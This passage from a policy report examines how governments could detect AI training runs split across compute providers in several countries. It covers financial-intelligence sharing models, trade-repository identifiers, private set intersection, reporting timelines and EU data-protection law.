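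2. Nobody may divide a training run among providers, customers, dates or countries in order to prevent a job record or a developer's notification, or help anyone else to do so.
3. A developer that has notified the authority of the whole run, including every site, has not committed the offence.

The third clause is there because developers often have good reasons to use several sites. It would spare honest developers from proving why they chose those sites, and give developers unsure about the rules a simple way to stay safe.

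The offence would add less than it does in banking. The duty to report cash falls on the bank, so without section 5324 a customer who split a deposit might break no rule. The EU's AI Act already requires the developer to notify the Commission of the total, however it divides the work, so a developer that hides a split run of a model for the EU market already breaks the law. The new offence would mainly reach resellers and shell companies that knowingly help. It would also cover developers that have no duty to notify but try to keep their jobs out of the records.

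The American cash-structuring offence is a poor model here because it concerns transactions with domestic financial institutions. A direct copy would cover a training run split among four providers in one country, but not one split among providers in four countries. To cover both, each country would have to count foreign jobs towards its own offence, and its prosecutors would need evidence from abroad to prove them.

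### FIU.net and Ma3tch

EU countries have their own network, FIU.net. According to Couvée's *EU Upgrades Financial-Intelligence Sharing Portal*, it started in 2002 and now connects the FIUs of the 27 member states and Norway with Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol hosted the network until 2021, when the European Commission took it over after the EU's data-protection supervisor objected to Europol's role. The Commission launched a rebuilt version in February 2025.

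FIU.net's matching tool, Ma3tch, lets an FIU check whether a foreign counterpart already has information on a person without sending that person's name to every country. IFC Review's *EU financial crime intelligence sharing platform upgrade goes live* quotes the Commission as saying that the new version can do this in real time, using pseudonymised data that FIUs share.

In simplified form, it works as follows:

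1. France's FIU writes the names and birth dates of its subjects in a standard format and converts each into a short code with a one-way function, which always produces the same code from the same details but cannot be run backwards.
2. It sends the list of codes, called a filter, to the other FIUs.
3. Spain's FIU converts its own subjects' details with the same function and looks for matching codes.
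4. If it finds one, it sends France an ordinary request about that person.

The codes are deliberately short, so some unrelated names match by accident. If each code has 20 binary digits, there are 1,048,576 possible codes, and an unrelated Spanish name has about a 0.5% chance of matching one of 5,000 people in France's filter. If Spain checks 10,000 unrelated names, it gets about 48 false hits, which France can rule out when Spain asks about them. Longer codes would produce fewer false hits, but anyone who guessed a name and got a match could then be nearly certain that France had a file on that person.

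*Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations* (Geelhoed and Hoving, 2021) describes a similar arrangement called FCInet, through which tax and criminal investigators send each other filters without waiting for a request. This makes filters attractive for split runs, because the authority in A could search for its customer in B, C and D without first knowing that they were involved.

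But the protection depends on a large number of possible names. Perhaps 200 companies could rent thousands of advanced chips, and an official with B's filter could test them all. If the filter contained 50 customers and used the same 20-digit codes, the expected number of false hits would be about 0.01, so the official would learn almost exactly who B's customers were. Ma3tch would also miss a developer that used different companies in each country, unless the filters included the beneficial owner. The authorities couldn't tell the size of a job from a hit, so they would still have to exchange the figures before adding them up.

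### Deciding which reports to send abroad

EU law requires FIUs to forward reports that concern another member state. According to AMLA (2026), FIUs differ in how they decide which reports qualify, and this causes delays and legal uncertainty. In July 2026, AMLA opened a consultation on common criteria that FIU.net could apply automatically, to prevent FIUs from sharing too much or too little.

Under the draft, an FIU can forward the whole report or a small set of core data. Dnews' *EU Anti-Money-Laundering Watchdog Seeks Overhaul of Cross-Border Intelligence Sharing* gives the example of a company with accounts in Greece. The Greek FIU would first receive the core data, check whether the company appeared in a Greek tax or smuggling case, and ask for the full file if it did. AMLA reasons that the recipient usually knows better than the sender whether the information matters.

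The same two steps would work for job records. A could send B the customer, owner, dates and estimated FLOP, and B could search its own records for a job that fits. The difficulty is that A must first choose B. A report about money normally contains a foreign account or address, so the FIU knows where to send it, but a job record may contain neither.

Dnews also describes a complete record of who sent what, who asked for more and what happened next. AMLA and other FIUs could use it to identify an authority that repeatedly failed to request files that later proved important. For computing, a similar record could help with governments that would rather not investigate their own leading developers. It would show their partners that these governments had received the information and ignored it, though it couldn't make them act.

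More than twenty years after FIU.net began, AMLA found that FIUs still often attach documents in different layouts and with different levels of detail. AMLA finished a set of common templates on 3 July 2026 and sent them to the Commission for adoption. Some technical requirements, including full integration with FIU.net, will not apply until July 2028, according to AMLA (2026). Countries would avoid much of this work if they started with one format for job records.

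The templates also change the default for consent. Until now, FIUs have often asked for permission case by case. In future, the sender's form will allow the recipient to pass information to any competent national authority unless the sender chooses a narrower permission and gives a reason. AMLA considered the opposite default, which would have been more secure, but rejected it because it would create more work. The stricter default would make more sense for records of large computing jobs, because there would be few enough of them for authorities to give consent individually.

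### Joint analyses

In a joint analysis, two or more FIUs examine a case together and share data, methods and tools. This comes closest to what the four-country example requires, because analysts from A, B, C and D could combine their records and add up the FLOP.

AMLA is supposed to make such work routine in the EU. It began operating in Frankfurt in July 2025, and by the end of that year six national FIUs had sent it a delegate, according to its *2025 Annual Report Key Achievements* (2026). It plans to have a full team of 27 delegates during 2026, according to its *Single Programming Document 2026–2028* (2026). AMLA will choose cases and pass the results to national authorities and, where relevant, to EU bodies such as Europol and the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO). The Commission must also hand FIU.net over to AMLA by 10 July 2027, according to the legal text reproduced in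 Springlex's *Article 73 Transitional management of FIU.net* (2024).

There are no results to judge yet. AMLA planned to coordinate its first joint analysis by the end of 2026, according to a headline on AMLP Forum's *AMLA Chair appears before EP's ECON and LIBE committees*. Its budget should rise from €13.6 million in 2025 to €96 million in 2028, with 432 staff, but much of that will pay for supervising banks. The plan allows three years to build up the central body, even with an existing network, a common legal system and 27 FIUs that already know each other.

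### How many reports lead anywhere

Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) found that FIUs in the EU received almost a million reports in 2014, about two-thirds of them in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Authorities investigated only about 10% of the reports further, a share that had not changed since 2006.

Volumes are higher in the United States, where the FIU, FinCEN, received about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions in fiscal year 2023, according to its review of that year. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 banks that had together filed more than 640,000 suspicion reports in a year. At the median bank, about 4% of those reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. Banks that want lighter rules have an interest in a low figure, and this one leaves out cases in which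 investigators used a report from FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. A report that prompts no action at first can also become useful when a second bank reports the same person.

A bank that fails to report a criminal may face a large fine, while an unnecessary report costs it very little, so it has little reason to hold back. In a model from the economist Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), banks report nearly everything once fines are high enough, and the authority can no longer tell which transactions they actually found suspicious. Takáts suggests smaller fines and even charging banks a fee for each report.

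Figures on what FIUs send each other are harder to find. AMLA assessed the costs and benefits of its new templates without numbers, because none were available and it thought collecting them would burden FIUs too much. So no study measures the effect of FIU cooperation as the deposit studies did for tax exchange, and the case for it rests more on practitioners' experience.

FIUs are also slow compared with a training run. Suppose the provider in A notices something odd on day 10 and takes 30 days to report it, the usual time limit for US banks. If A's analysts need another month and B answers their request within 30 business days, the reply arrives around day 112, after the run in the example ended on day 100. Staff shortages would make this worse. The head of Luxembourg's FIU said that AMLA's arrival and the EU's reforms had taken up a large share of the country's resources in 2025, according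 to ACAMS's *MiCA, AMLA and AI compliance in Europe in 2025*.

### Suspicion without known cases

Computing authorities would have far fewer records to examine than financial intelligence units do. FinCEN receives more than 12,000 suspicion reports a day. If there were 2,000 large computing jobs a year and 20 authorities shared them equally, each would receive 100, and an analyst could read every one. Only a limited number of companies can host such jobs, so an authority could also train the companies' staff and call them with questions. Banks are asked to select what they report mainly because nobody could examine all their transactions, and that reason hardly applies to large computing jobs.

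Bank employees have a much better idea of what to look for than anyone trying to detect a split training run. Police and prosecutors have proved thousands of money-laundering cases, and FIUs have used them to draw up lists of warning signs. AMLA plans to issue its own list by July 2027. Nobody has publicly identified a concealed split run, so any list for computing would be guesswork. It might include a customer that won't name its owner, a reseller that doesn't know who uses its chips, or regular traffic to a data centre that the customer never mentioned. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, and nobody can yet measure how often it does.

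If governments fined providers for failing to report "suspicious" jobs, providers would probably report everything, as banks do, but with less idea than banks have of what is suspicious. It would be better to require a job record for every job above a fixed size and leave reports of suspicion voluntary, at least at first. The Netherlands already has a similar system for financial transactions. Businesses report "unusual" transactions, some of them according to fixed criteria, and the FIU decides which ones are suspicious.

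Authorities would also have to decide whether to ask the developer about a suspicious training run. Banks generally may not tell clients that they have reported them, because a criminal would move the money. Asking the developer could settle an innocent case in a day, but it would also warn a dishonest developer. An authority can first search developers' notifications without alerting anyone, and then decide whether to obtain the foreign job records before it contacts anyone.

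## How could an exchange of computing records be built?

The systems used by tax authorities and financial intelligence units would both need changes to work for computing, because it is not obvious which country a job record should be sent to, and each part of a split run looks normal on its own. Governments would have to decide who may search whose records, and how much an official may see before there is a reason to see more.

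### Four designs

Suppose 20 authorities take part and together collect 2,000 records of large jobs a year.

With bilateral requests, an authority asks a counterpart about a particular customer. This requires setting up almost nothing new, but an authority in country A without a lead would have to ask 19 others the same question. Doing that for all 2,000 jobs would take 38,000 requests a year.

The simplest form of automatic exchange sends every record to all 20 members, so that each can add them up. Each member's authority then holds the whole collection. If every authority had a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and breaches were independent, the chance that at least one would leak the collection that year would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

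A central body would pool the records, look for jobs that could be parts of the same training run, and alert only the countries concerned. On the same assumption, the risk to the whole collection falls to 1%, though a single store of records on the world's largest computing jobs would attract more capable thieves.

In hit/no-hit matching, which the EU's Ma3tch tool uses, each country keeps its own records. An authority learns only that a counterpart has a matching customer, and then requests the file.

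| Design | What each authority sees | Speed | Cost | What a leak at one authority exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral requests | Answers to its own questions | Weeks per request, once it has a lead | Low to set up, high per case | Its own records and the answers |
| Automatic exchange | Every member's records | Days after each transfer | Medium, but all 20 repeat the analysis | All 2,000 records |
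| Central body | Groups of jobs that involve its territory | Days after each report | High | Its own records and the alerts; a leak at the centre exposes everything |
| Hit/no-hit matching, then a request | Hits, then the files it asks for | Hours for a hit, weeks for a file | Medium | Its own records and the files it received |

The cost column is only a rough ranking. The last column matters because a rival who saw a leaked record would learn who was training a large model, how large it was and when it would finish. Thieves would also learn which data centre held the unfinished model.

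The designs differ most when a developer rents under several names. With automatic exchange or a central body, analysts can still compare hardware, dates and traffic across records. Hit/no-hit matching exposes the least information, but it would miss such a developer. A compromise is a central index that holds only the fields needed to link jobs, while contracts and invoices stay with the national authority.

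### Sharing between providers

Cloud companies could also tell each other about their customers directly. Seferis and Fist think they might do this voluntarily before any regulator exists, and Heim and colleagues suggest privacy-preserving exchanges between providers to spot runs that a customer has split into segments. This could be the fastest method, since the provider in A could check with the other three on the day of a booking.

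Cloud companies could also use a list of who is renting how many chips, and until when, to decide what prices to quote. In a market with few sellers, exchanging such lists makes it easier to keep prices high or avoid competing for each other's customers. The US Supreme Court ruled on a similar practice in *United States v. Container Corporation* in 1969. Companies that made about 90% of the corrugated boxes shipped from plants in the south-eastern United States had told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. The Court found that they had broken antitrust law even though they had no agreement to fix prices. EU competition law also restricts exchanges of sensitive commercial information between competitors.

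Heim and colleagues expect oversight of compute providers to have little effect on competition because it would cover only the largest providers and workloads. They say, however, that the antitrust questions need a broader analysis. If companies shared records directly, their small number would increase the risk to competition, because exchanges of information do the most harm in concentrated markets.

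A statute could solve the antitrust problem within one country. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchanged information about cyber threats for security purposes. But a split run involves several countries, and an American exemption would not bind competition authorities elsewhere. It seems simpler to have providers report to an authority rather than to each other.

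### What derivatives regulators tried after 2008

Financial regulators have already tried to add up records from many countries, in their case records of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a currency. Banks had traded many of these privately, or "over the counter", and in the 2008 financial crisis no authority could see who owed what to whom. In 2009 the G20 leaders agreed that dealers should report all these private contracts to trade repositories, which store the details.

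This produced a lot of separate collections. The FSB (2014), or Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, counted 25 repositories in 11 jurisdictions that were operating or had announced plans to. It compared three ways to get a global total:

1. One physical database holds a copy of everything.
2. The data is "logically centralised", which A-Team Insight, a trade publication, explains as federated collection and storage. Records stay in several places, but authorities can use them as one collection.
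3. Each authority collects raw data from the repositories and adds it up itself.

The FSB strongly preferred the first two options. The third was the only one available at the time, and it met only part of the authorities' needs. This supports keeping computing records in a central pool or index rather than having 20 authorities each do their own calculations.

The FSB's *Feasibility Study on Approaches to Aggregate OTC Derivatives Data* (2014) recommended common identifiers, consistent data and changes to the law, with work on a global mechanism to aggregate the data proceeding alongside work on the identifiers. But when the FSB announced the study, it put off further work on technology and costs until the identifiers and legal changes had progressed. In a later report, quoted in Markets Media's *Legal Barriers Hinder Trade Reporting Data*, the FSB still referred to a possible future decision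 on the mechanism.

#### The identifiers

Regulators eventually got their identifiers. The legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company. The unique transaction identifier (UTI) has up to 52 characters and begins with the LEI of the company that generates it, followed by that company's own code for the trade. According to the Regulatory Oversight Committee, the international body that oversees these codes, a trade must keep the same UTI throughout its life and in every report, so that nobody counts it twice. The unique product identifier (UPI) describes the type of contract.

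Technical guidance for both the UTI and the UPI appeared in 2017, and A-Team Insight later reported that harmonisation should be complete towards the end of 2022. But US reporting with the UPI began in early 2024, according to the OFR (2024), a research office in the US Treasury. A-Team Insight's *Firms in the US Prepare to Meet Compliance Date for UPI* listed later start dates for the EU, Britain, Australia and Singapore, followed by Japan in April 2025. Hong Kong's deadline was 29 September 2025, according to Subramanian (2025) in *HKMA’s Trade Reporting Rewrite*. That was sixteen years after the G20 decision, and Sutcliffe (2025), in *Proposed OTC ISIN modifications, and a look forward to UPI Regulatory Reporting*, was still looking ahead to further jurisdictions.

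#### What held it up

Technology seems to have been a minor obstacle. One repository said it could connect a foreign regulator within weeks of an agreement, according to the FSB's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018). The legal obstacles took much longer to address. Some countries' secrecy rules prevented firms from naming the other party to a trade, so five jurisdictions let firms mask the name. Masking usually affected 5% of trades or fewer, but 11% of equity derivatives trades in one repository. A gap of 5% does little harm to an estimate of risk in the whole market, but it would do far more harm in a search for concealed training runs, because a developer could choose to rent computing power where providers are allowed to mask customers' names.

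Governments also attached conditions to access. Until December 2015, US law required foreign authorities to promise to cover legal costs that might arise from the data they received. The EU required an international agreement with any country that had its own repository, and no country sought direct access on those terms. Some repositories that did allow foreign access told the FSB that no foreign authority had begun to apply. Removing a legal barrier therefore does not guarantee that anyone will use the data. A computing exchange that relies on officials to search the records could go unused, so regular automatic matching would be safer.

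The Regulatory Oversight Committee can't force national regulators to follow a common approach. An industry source told the trade publication FOW (2021) that this lack of authority can be seen in the differences between national rules, for example on whether one or both parties must report a trade. For WatersTechnology's *Will there ever be one TR to rule them all?*, a journalist asked eight people in the industry whether there would ever be a single global trade repository, and the consensus was that there was no chance.

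A computing exchange would handle far less data than derivatives repositories, which take in many millions of records. Two thousand records fit in a spreadsheet. But most of the delays in derivatives reporting involved laws and competing national rules, and having fewer records would not reduce those problems.

### An identifier for each training run

Governments could copy the Unique Transaction Identifier (UTI) almost directly. A developer would generate one code per training run, made up of its Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) and a serial number, and give it to every provider it rents from. Each provider would put the code in its job record. An authority could then add up the computing used by all jobs with the same code, without comparing hardware or dates.

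The code for a training run would work like a UTI. It would stay the same if the run paused or moved to another country. If a second company continued training the model, the new code would refer to the old one, as happens when one derivatives trade replaces another. A company that trained four unrelated models would use four codes, so nobody would mistake them for one run.

A developer that wants to conceal a run would leave the code out or give each provider a different one. Where both parties to a derivatives trade must report it, regulators can notice that the reports disagree. Training lacks this safeguard because only the developer needs to know that the jobs in a split run belong together, and each provider can honestly pass on whatever code it receives.

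The identifier would still help indirectly by removing honest developers' jobs from the search. Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 jobs carried codes that matched a developer's declaration. The other 100 would form 4,950 pairs. At the false-match rate of 0.1% assumed earlier, analysts would get about five false matches instead of 2,000. This assumes the declarations are true, so authorities would need to check a sample of them.

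A provider could also refuse large jobs that lack a code. A dishonest developer would then have to make a false statement, which is easier to prove than the intent behind an omission. EU securities rules have worked similarly since 2018, requiring investment firms to obtain a client's legal entity identifier (LEI) before carrying out trades they must report.

### Comparing customer lists without revealing them

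Authorities may be unwilling to show each other their full lists of large computing customers. Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the names on both their lists while keeping the others hidden. One version uses the fact that raising a number to one power and then another gives the same result in either order.

Suppose A's customers are Alder, Birch and Cedar, and B's are Birch, Dogwood and Elm.

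1. A and B use a public rule to turn each name into a number. Birch becomes 3. They agree to keep only the remainder after dividing every result by 23.
2. Each chooses a secret power. A chooses 3 and B chooses 5.
3. A raises its numbers to the power of 3 and sends them to B. For Birch, 3^3 = 27, which leaves 4.
4. B raises these to the power of 5 and returns them in the same order. Birch is now 4^5 = 1,024, which leaves 12.
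5. B raises its own numbers to the power of 5 and sends them to A in random order. A raises them to the power of 3. B's entry for Birch goes from 3 to 13 and then also to 12.
6. A looks for numbers that appear on both lists. It finds 12 and knows from the order in step 4 that this is Birch.

| Customer | On whose list | Starting number | After the owner's power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
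| Alder | A | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Birch | A | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Cedar | A | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Birch | B | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Dogwood | B | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Elm | B | 9 | 8 | 6 |

A learns that B also has Birch as a customer, but not who B's other two customers are. B learns only how many names A has, until A tells it about the match. With numbers this small, either side could work out the other's secret power by trial and error. Real systems use numbers with dozens or hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the secret power from numbers that large.

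This improves on Ma3tch's filters, which an official could test against every plausible company in private, because A can't test a name without B's help. But A could still put all 200 companies that might rent thousands of chips on its own list and find out which of them were B's customers. Members would have to prevent this with audits that check each entry against a real job record.

The method finds only exact matches. "Birch Computing Ltd" and "Birch Computing Limited" would produce unrelated numbers. The authorities could avoid that by comparing LEIs instead of names, but each subsidiary has its own LEI. Comparing the ultimate parent's LEI would link subsidiaries that openly belong to one group, but not shell companies whose owner the authorities don't know.

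A match does not show how much computation the jobs used. Another protocol can add up the figures without revealing them. Each of the four authorities divides its FLOP figure into four random parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each then adds up the parts it holds and announces the result. The four results add up to the total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, without any authority disclosing its own figure. With only two authorities, each could work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total. If the total is above the reporting threshold, investigators will need the files anyway, so the protocol mainly protects customers whose total is below it.

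### How fast the records would have to move

Seferis and Fist put the typical length of a frontier training run at about 100 days. A 100-day run starting on 1 January 2027 would end on 10 April. How soon another authority could learn of it depends on the reporting schedule and the collection threshold.

| Reporting rule | When other authorities could have the records | Stage of the run |
|---|---|---|
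| CRS calendar | September 2028 | About 17 months after the end |
| Quarterly, with a month to report | 30 April 2027 | 20 days after the end |
| Monthly, jobs above 10^25 FLOP | Early March 2027 | About two months in |
| Monthly, jobs above 10^24 FLOP | Early February 2027 | About one month in |
| When the customer books, if the booking exceeds 10^25 FLOP | December 2026 or earlier | Before the start |

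The monthly rows are based on providers reporting on the first business day of the next month, as chip suppliers must under the US rule. Each site in the example performs about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so it passes 10^24 FLOP on the fourth day and 10^25 on 6 February. With the higher collection threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the January reports would therefore not include the jobs.

By the end of February the four jobs would have performed about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total, and they would pass 10^26 on 2 April. Authorities would have a month's warning only if the records included the booked end date, because the total for completed work would still be well below 10^26. Reports at the time of booking would come even earlier, though customers may later change or cancel their bookings.

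In the sequential version, where 8,000 chips run for 100 days in each country in turn, the job in B would pass 10^25 on 17 May and appear in the report due on 1 June. The job in A would have ended by then, so A would need to have kept its record. Keeping records for at least 18 months would cover the longest run that Seferis and Fist consider likely. The total would not pass 10^26 until 1 January 2028, seven months after the first possible match.

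### The four-country run from report to decision

Assume that A, B, C and D are all members, that the same company rents all four sites, and that it has declared nothing. Providers report monthly on jobs above 10^25 FLOP. The law in all four countries requires a developer to notify the authority once it knows that a run will pass 10^26, as the EU's AI Act does for its own threshold. The procedure could then go as follows:

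1. **1 March, report.** Each provider sends a job record to the authority in its own country, with the customer's LEI, the number of chips and the booked end date. It does not contact other providers.
2. **3 March, domestic check.** Each authority searches developers' notifications for a run that would explain the job, and finds none.
3. **8 March, match.** The authorities compare their lists in pairs. A learns that B, C and D have the same customer. If a secretariat operates the software, it may report hits but may not open files.
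4. **9 March, request.** A now has grounds to ask B, C and D for their records. Each of the three decides under its own law whether it may send them. With a deadline of ten business days, the files arrive by 23 March.
5. **24 March, joint inquiry.** Analysts from the four authorities add up the jobs and get 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Since the run would stay under the threshold below about 37%, each authority asks the provider on its territory for measured utilisation and traffic. None of them may question a provider in another country.
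6. **30 March, contact with the developer.** The authorities agree on one of them to write to the company, preferably the one in the company's home country. The company may be able to show that it is training four separate models, which would close the case.
7. **6 April, decision.** If it was one run, each government acts under its own law. It can accept a late notification, impose a fine or, if the law allows, order the provider in its country to suspend the job. The joint team can recommend a measure but cannot impose one.

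This schedule is optimistic, since it assumes replies in less than half the 30 business days that FIUs aim for, and the run would still pass 10^26 four days before the decision. A collection threshold of 10^24 would make every step four weeks earlier and put the decision on 9 March, with a month of training left. Even then, one government could undo much of the effect. If A, B and C suspended the jobs and D did not, the developer would lose three-quarters of its chips but could continue from its latest checkpoint in D.

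If four shell companies had rented the sites, the procedure would stop at step 3 because the lists would have no name in common. A central index might find the run by comparing beneficial owners, dates and traffic, but it would also produce false matches.

### Who could host it

The network of government institutes that test AI models is an obvious basis for the exchange. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* names Britain as the network's coordinator and lists ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

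The network's members have technical staff and know the leading developers, but their joint work is about how to test models. The network completed its first guidance document in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. According to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document advises outside evaluators on matters such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. Collecting customer records from cloud companies would be a different job and would require legal powers.

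Sharing job records through the network could also damage the institutes' existing work. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) warns that AI companies may withhold information from an institute that shares it too widely, unless the law requires them to provide it. She recommends that the British and American institutes share evaluation standards freely but keep sensitive proprietary information out of the network by default, and perhaps share it bilaterally with trusted allies. She doesn't discuss job records, but a company's chip rentals are also commercially sensitive. The network would be better suited to writing a common method for estimating a job's FLOP and utilisation, which the exchange would need anyway.

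The OECD has the most experience with bulk exchange and with reviewing whether countries meet their obligations. But its tax treaty doesn't cover computing records, so governments would need a new agreement and, in many countries, a different authority to collect the data.

Heim and colleagues propose a new body, modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, that would align national rules and help members share information. The Task Force doesn't hold bank records, so a computing version would still need someone to match records from different countries. For close allies, Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the government of the customer's home country, which would then exchange some of the information with the provider's own government. This would suit a developer that rents all its computing through one company, but if a developer rented through subsidiaries in several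 countries, its records would be split among those countries' governments.

A small secretariat owned jointly by the national authorities could match records without holding anyone's files. Companies can already get legal entity identifiers (LEIs), so the secretariat would not have to create its own register. A central index would be a bigger step, since governments would have to agree where to keep it, who may search it and who is liable for a leak. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) left similar governance questions for further study in 2014, before it had settled on a design.

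## What do data-protection and secrecy laws allow?

When A asks B, C and D for their files on a shared customer, each has to decide whether it may send its file. That depends on what the file contains. A job record can include personal data, trade secrets and state secrets, and different laws protect each.

Personal data is information about an identifiable person, and in the EU the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs its use. A trade secret is business information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The size and end date of a training run would usually qualify. State secrets are information that a government has classified, which could include the fact that its army rents chips at a particular site.

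Trade-secret law mainly restrains competitors and former employees. The EU's directive on trade secrets does not override legal duties to give information to public authorities, so a provider could not use it to refuse to hand over a mandatory job record. State secrets are harder to obtain. The EU treaties let a member state withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its essential security interests, and the AI Act does not apply to systems made exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Any exchange would therefore probably exclude training runs for armed forces.

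### Which fields the GDPR covers

The GDPR protects people, not companies, and most customers who rent thousands of chips are companies.

| Field in the job record | Personal data under the GDPR? |
|---|---|
| Verified customer | No for a company; yes for an individual or a named contact person |
| Beneficial owner | Yes for a person; no for a parent company |
| Chip type and number | No, if the customer is a company |
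| Start and end | No, if the customer is a company |
| Estimated FLOP | No, if the customer is a company |
| Volume of outside traffic | No, if the customer is a company |
| Counterpart of outside traffic | Rarely, because a data centre's network address normally leads to a company |

Data-protection law can cover some information about companies. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that the name, signature and contact details of someone who represents a company are personal data. In 2010 it had accepted that a company can claim data-protection rights if its name identifies a person, as many family firms' names do.

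A record that gives the customer's legal entity identifier and parent company, the chips, the dates and the FLOP would normally contain no personal data, so EU authorities could send it abroad without using the GDPR's transfer rules. But such a record would not show which shell companies have the same owner. Authorities most need to know the beneficial owner when a developer is hiding, and the GDPR applies mainly to that field.

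Replacing the owners' names with codes would not fully solve this. *EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned coded comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, which an EU body had passed to a consultancy. As Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus* explains, the same data can be personal for the sender but not for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone. The EU's member states want to add a provision on this to the GDPR, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). But if B matches one of A's codes to its own list of owners, B knows who the person is. A secretariat that compared codes without access to names would have a better argument that it held no personal data.

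### Three routes out of the EU

Authorities in two EU countries can exchange personal data without following special transfer rules, although the GDPR's general principles still apply. If A is in the EU and D is not, A needs one of three legal routes to send D an owner's name.

The simplest legal basis for transferring personal data out of the EU is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to essentially the same standard as the EU. The decisions for the United Kingdom and South Korea cover public authorities. The one for the United States, the Data Privacy Framework, covers organisations that certify that they follow its rules. Government agencies do not certify, so it does not cover them. The framework is also vulnerable to legal challenge. The Court of Justice struck down its two predecessors in 2015 and 2020, and an appeal against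 the current framework is pending (Scott, 2026, *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*).

Without an adequacy decision, the authorities can sign a binding instrument, such as a treaty, that contains appropriate safeguards. These include limits on use, storage and onward transfer, and a way for people to enforce their rights. A non-binding arrangement can also work if a data-protection authority approves it. Securities regulators drew up such an arrangement in 2019 to exchange data with counterparts outside Europe. This route takes longer to set up, but it best suits a permanent exchange of computing records.

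The third is an exception in Article 49 of the GDPR for transfers necessary for important reasons of public interest. EU or national law must recognise the interest. The GDPR's preamble gives exchanges between competition, tax and customs authorities as examples, so cooperation between AI regulators could plausibly qualify. However, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, said in 2018 guidelines that authorities should not use the exception for large-scale, systematic transfers.

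The exception works better for individual requests than for bulk transfers because the sender has to show that each transfer is necessary. After a match, A can explain that D needs an owner's name because the jobs overlap, they add up to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and nobody has declared them. If A sent 2,000 records in bulk, it would also have to justify including the owners' names for the 1,900 jobs that matched a developer's declaration in the earlier example, which would be hard.

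### What the Court of Justice has accepted in other fields

The Court has given EU countries fairly wide room to request tax information from each other. In *Berlioz* (2017), Luxembourg had fined a company for refusing to answer questions from the French tax authority. The Court held that the company could challenge the order, but that judges should check only whether the requested information was manifestly irrelevant to the investigation.

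In a 2021 case, also from Luxembourg, the Court went further and accepted that a request need not name the people concerned. The requesting authority must show that it is investigating a limited group and reasonably suspects them of breaking a specific legal duty. By analogy, A could ask for the owners of any large jobs in D that exchanged data with the unexplained job in A, but not for the owners of all large jobs in D. However, both judgments concerned an EU tax directive, and the Court might well be stricter about a recipient outside the EU.

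The right to challenge an order can also cause delays. In 2020 the Court ruled that whoever is ordered to hand over information must be able to challenge the order in court first, while the taxpayer under investigation can be limited to other remedies. For computing, this means authorities would not have to warn the developer, but a provider could contest the order, and the proceedings could easily outlast a 100-day training run.

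The main tax precedent on bulk collection is a 2022 EU Court of Justice ruling on Latvia's tax authority, which wanted an online marketplace to keep supplying details of people who advertised cars. The Court said that authorities may not collect personal data "in a general and undifferentiated manner", according to PPC Land's *CJEU takes on FATCA* (2026). Authorities can still make bulk requests if they show that they need all the data and how long they need it.

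A 2017 opinion is more encouraging. The Court blocked an agreement under which airlines would have sent Canada data on every passenger flying there from the EU. But it accepted that Canada could receive data on all passengers, including those under no suspicion, and check it automatically before they arrived. It objected to vague rules on how officials could use the data, and to keeping the data for years after passengers had left Canada when nothing suggested they posed a risk. An exchange of computing records might therefore be able to cover all large jobs, if the law defined its purpose narrowly and required authorities to delete most personal data early.

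### The Belgian FATCA case

The most relevant dispute, still undecided, concerns FATCA, the American law under which foreign banks report accounts held by US citizens. In 2020, a Belgian who is American only because he was born in the United States complained to Belgium's data-protection authority, together with an association of "accidental Americans". They objected that Belgium sends their names, account numbers, balances and income to the US tax authority every year.

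The authority prohibited the transfers in May 2023. A Brussels court annulled that decision in December because the authority had not explained why it disagreed with its own inspectors, who had considered the transfers legal, according to Agence Europe's *Brussels Court of Appeal overturns decision of Belgian Data Protection Authority*. The annulment did not rest on a finding that the transfers were lawful. In April 2025 the authority again found violations and gave the finance ministry a year to fix them. The government appealed again, and at the end of 2025 the Brussels court referred 13 questions to the Court of Justice, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *FATCA* (2025). PPC Land expects an answer in 2027 or 2028.

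The Brussels court's questions in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-804/25, Autorité de protection des données* (2026) are a useful checklist for drafting an agreement to share data on computing. The court asks whether Belgium may send data on all US nationals without first selecting accounts that pose a risk of tax avoidance. It points out that the tax agreement sets no time limit for keeping the data and lets banks choose whether to apply the $50,000 reporting threshold. It also asks whether the safeguards must be written into the treaty itself, whether the Data Privacy Framework covers transfers of tax data, and whether it matters that the United States sends less data back.

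A computing exchange could do better on most of these points. It would cover perhaps 2,000 jobs a year, few of them using computing rented by individuals, and its treaty could set a fixed threshold and a deletion date. But it would still select jobs by size rather than suspicion, and a country that hosts few data centres could offer little in return.

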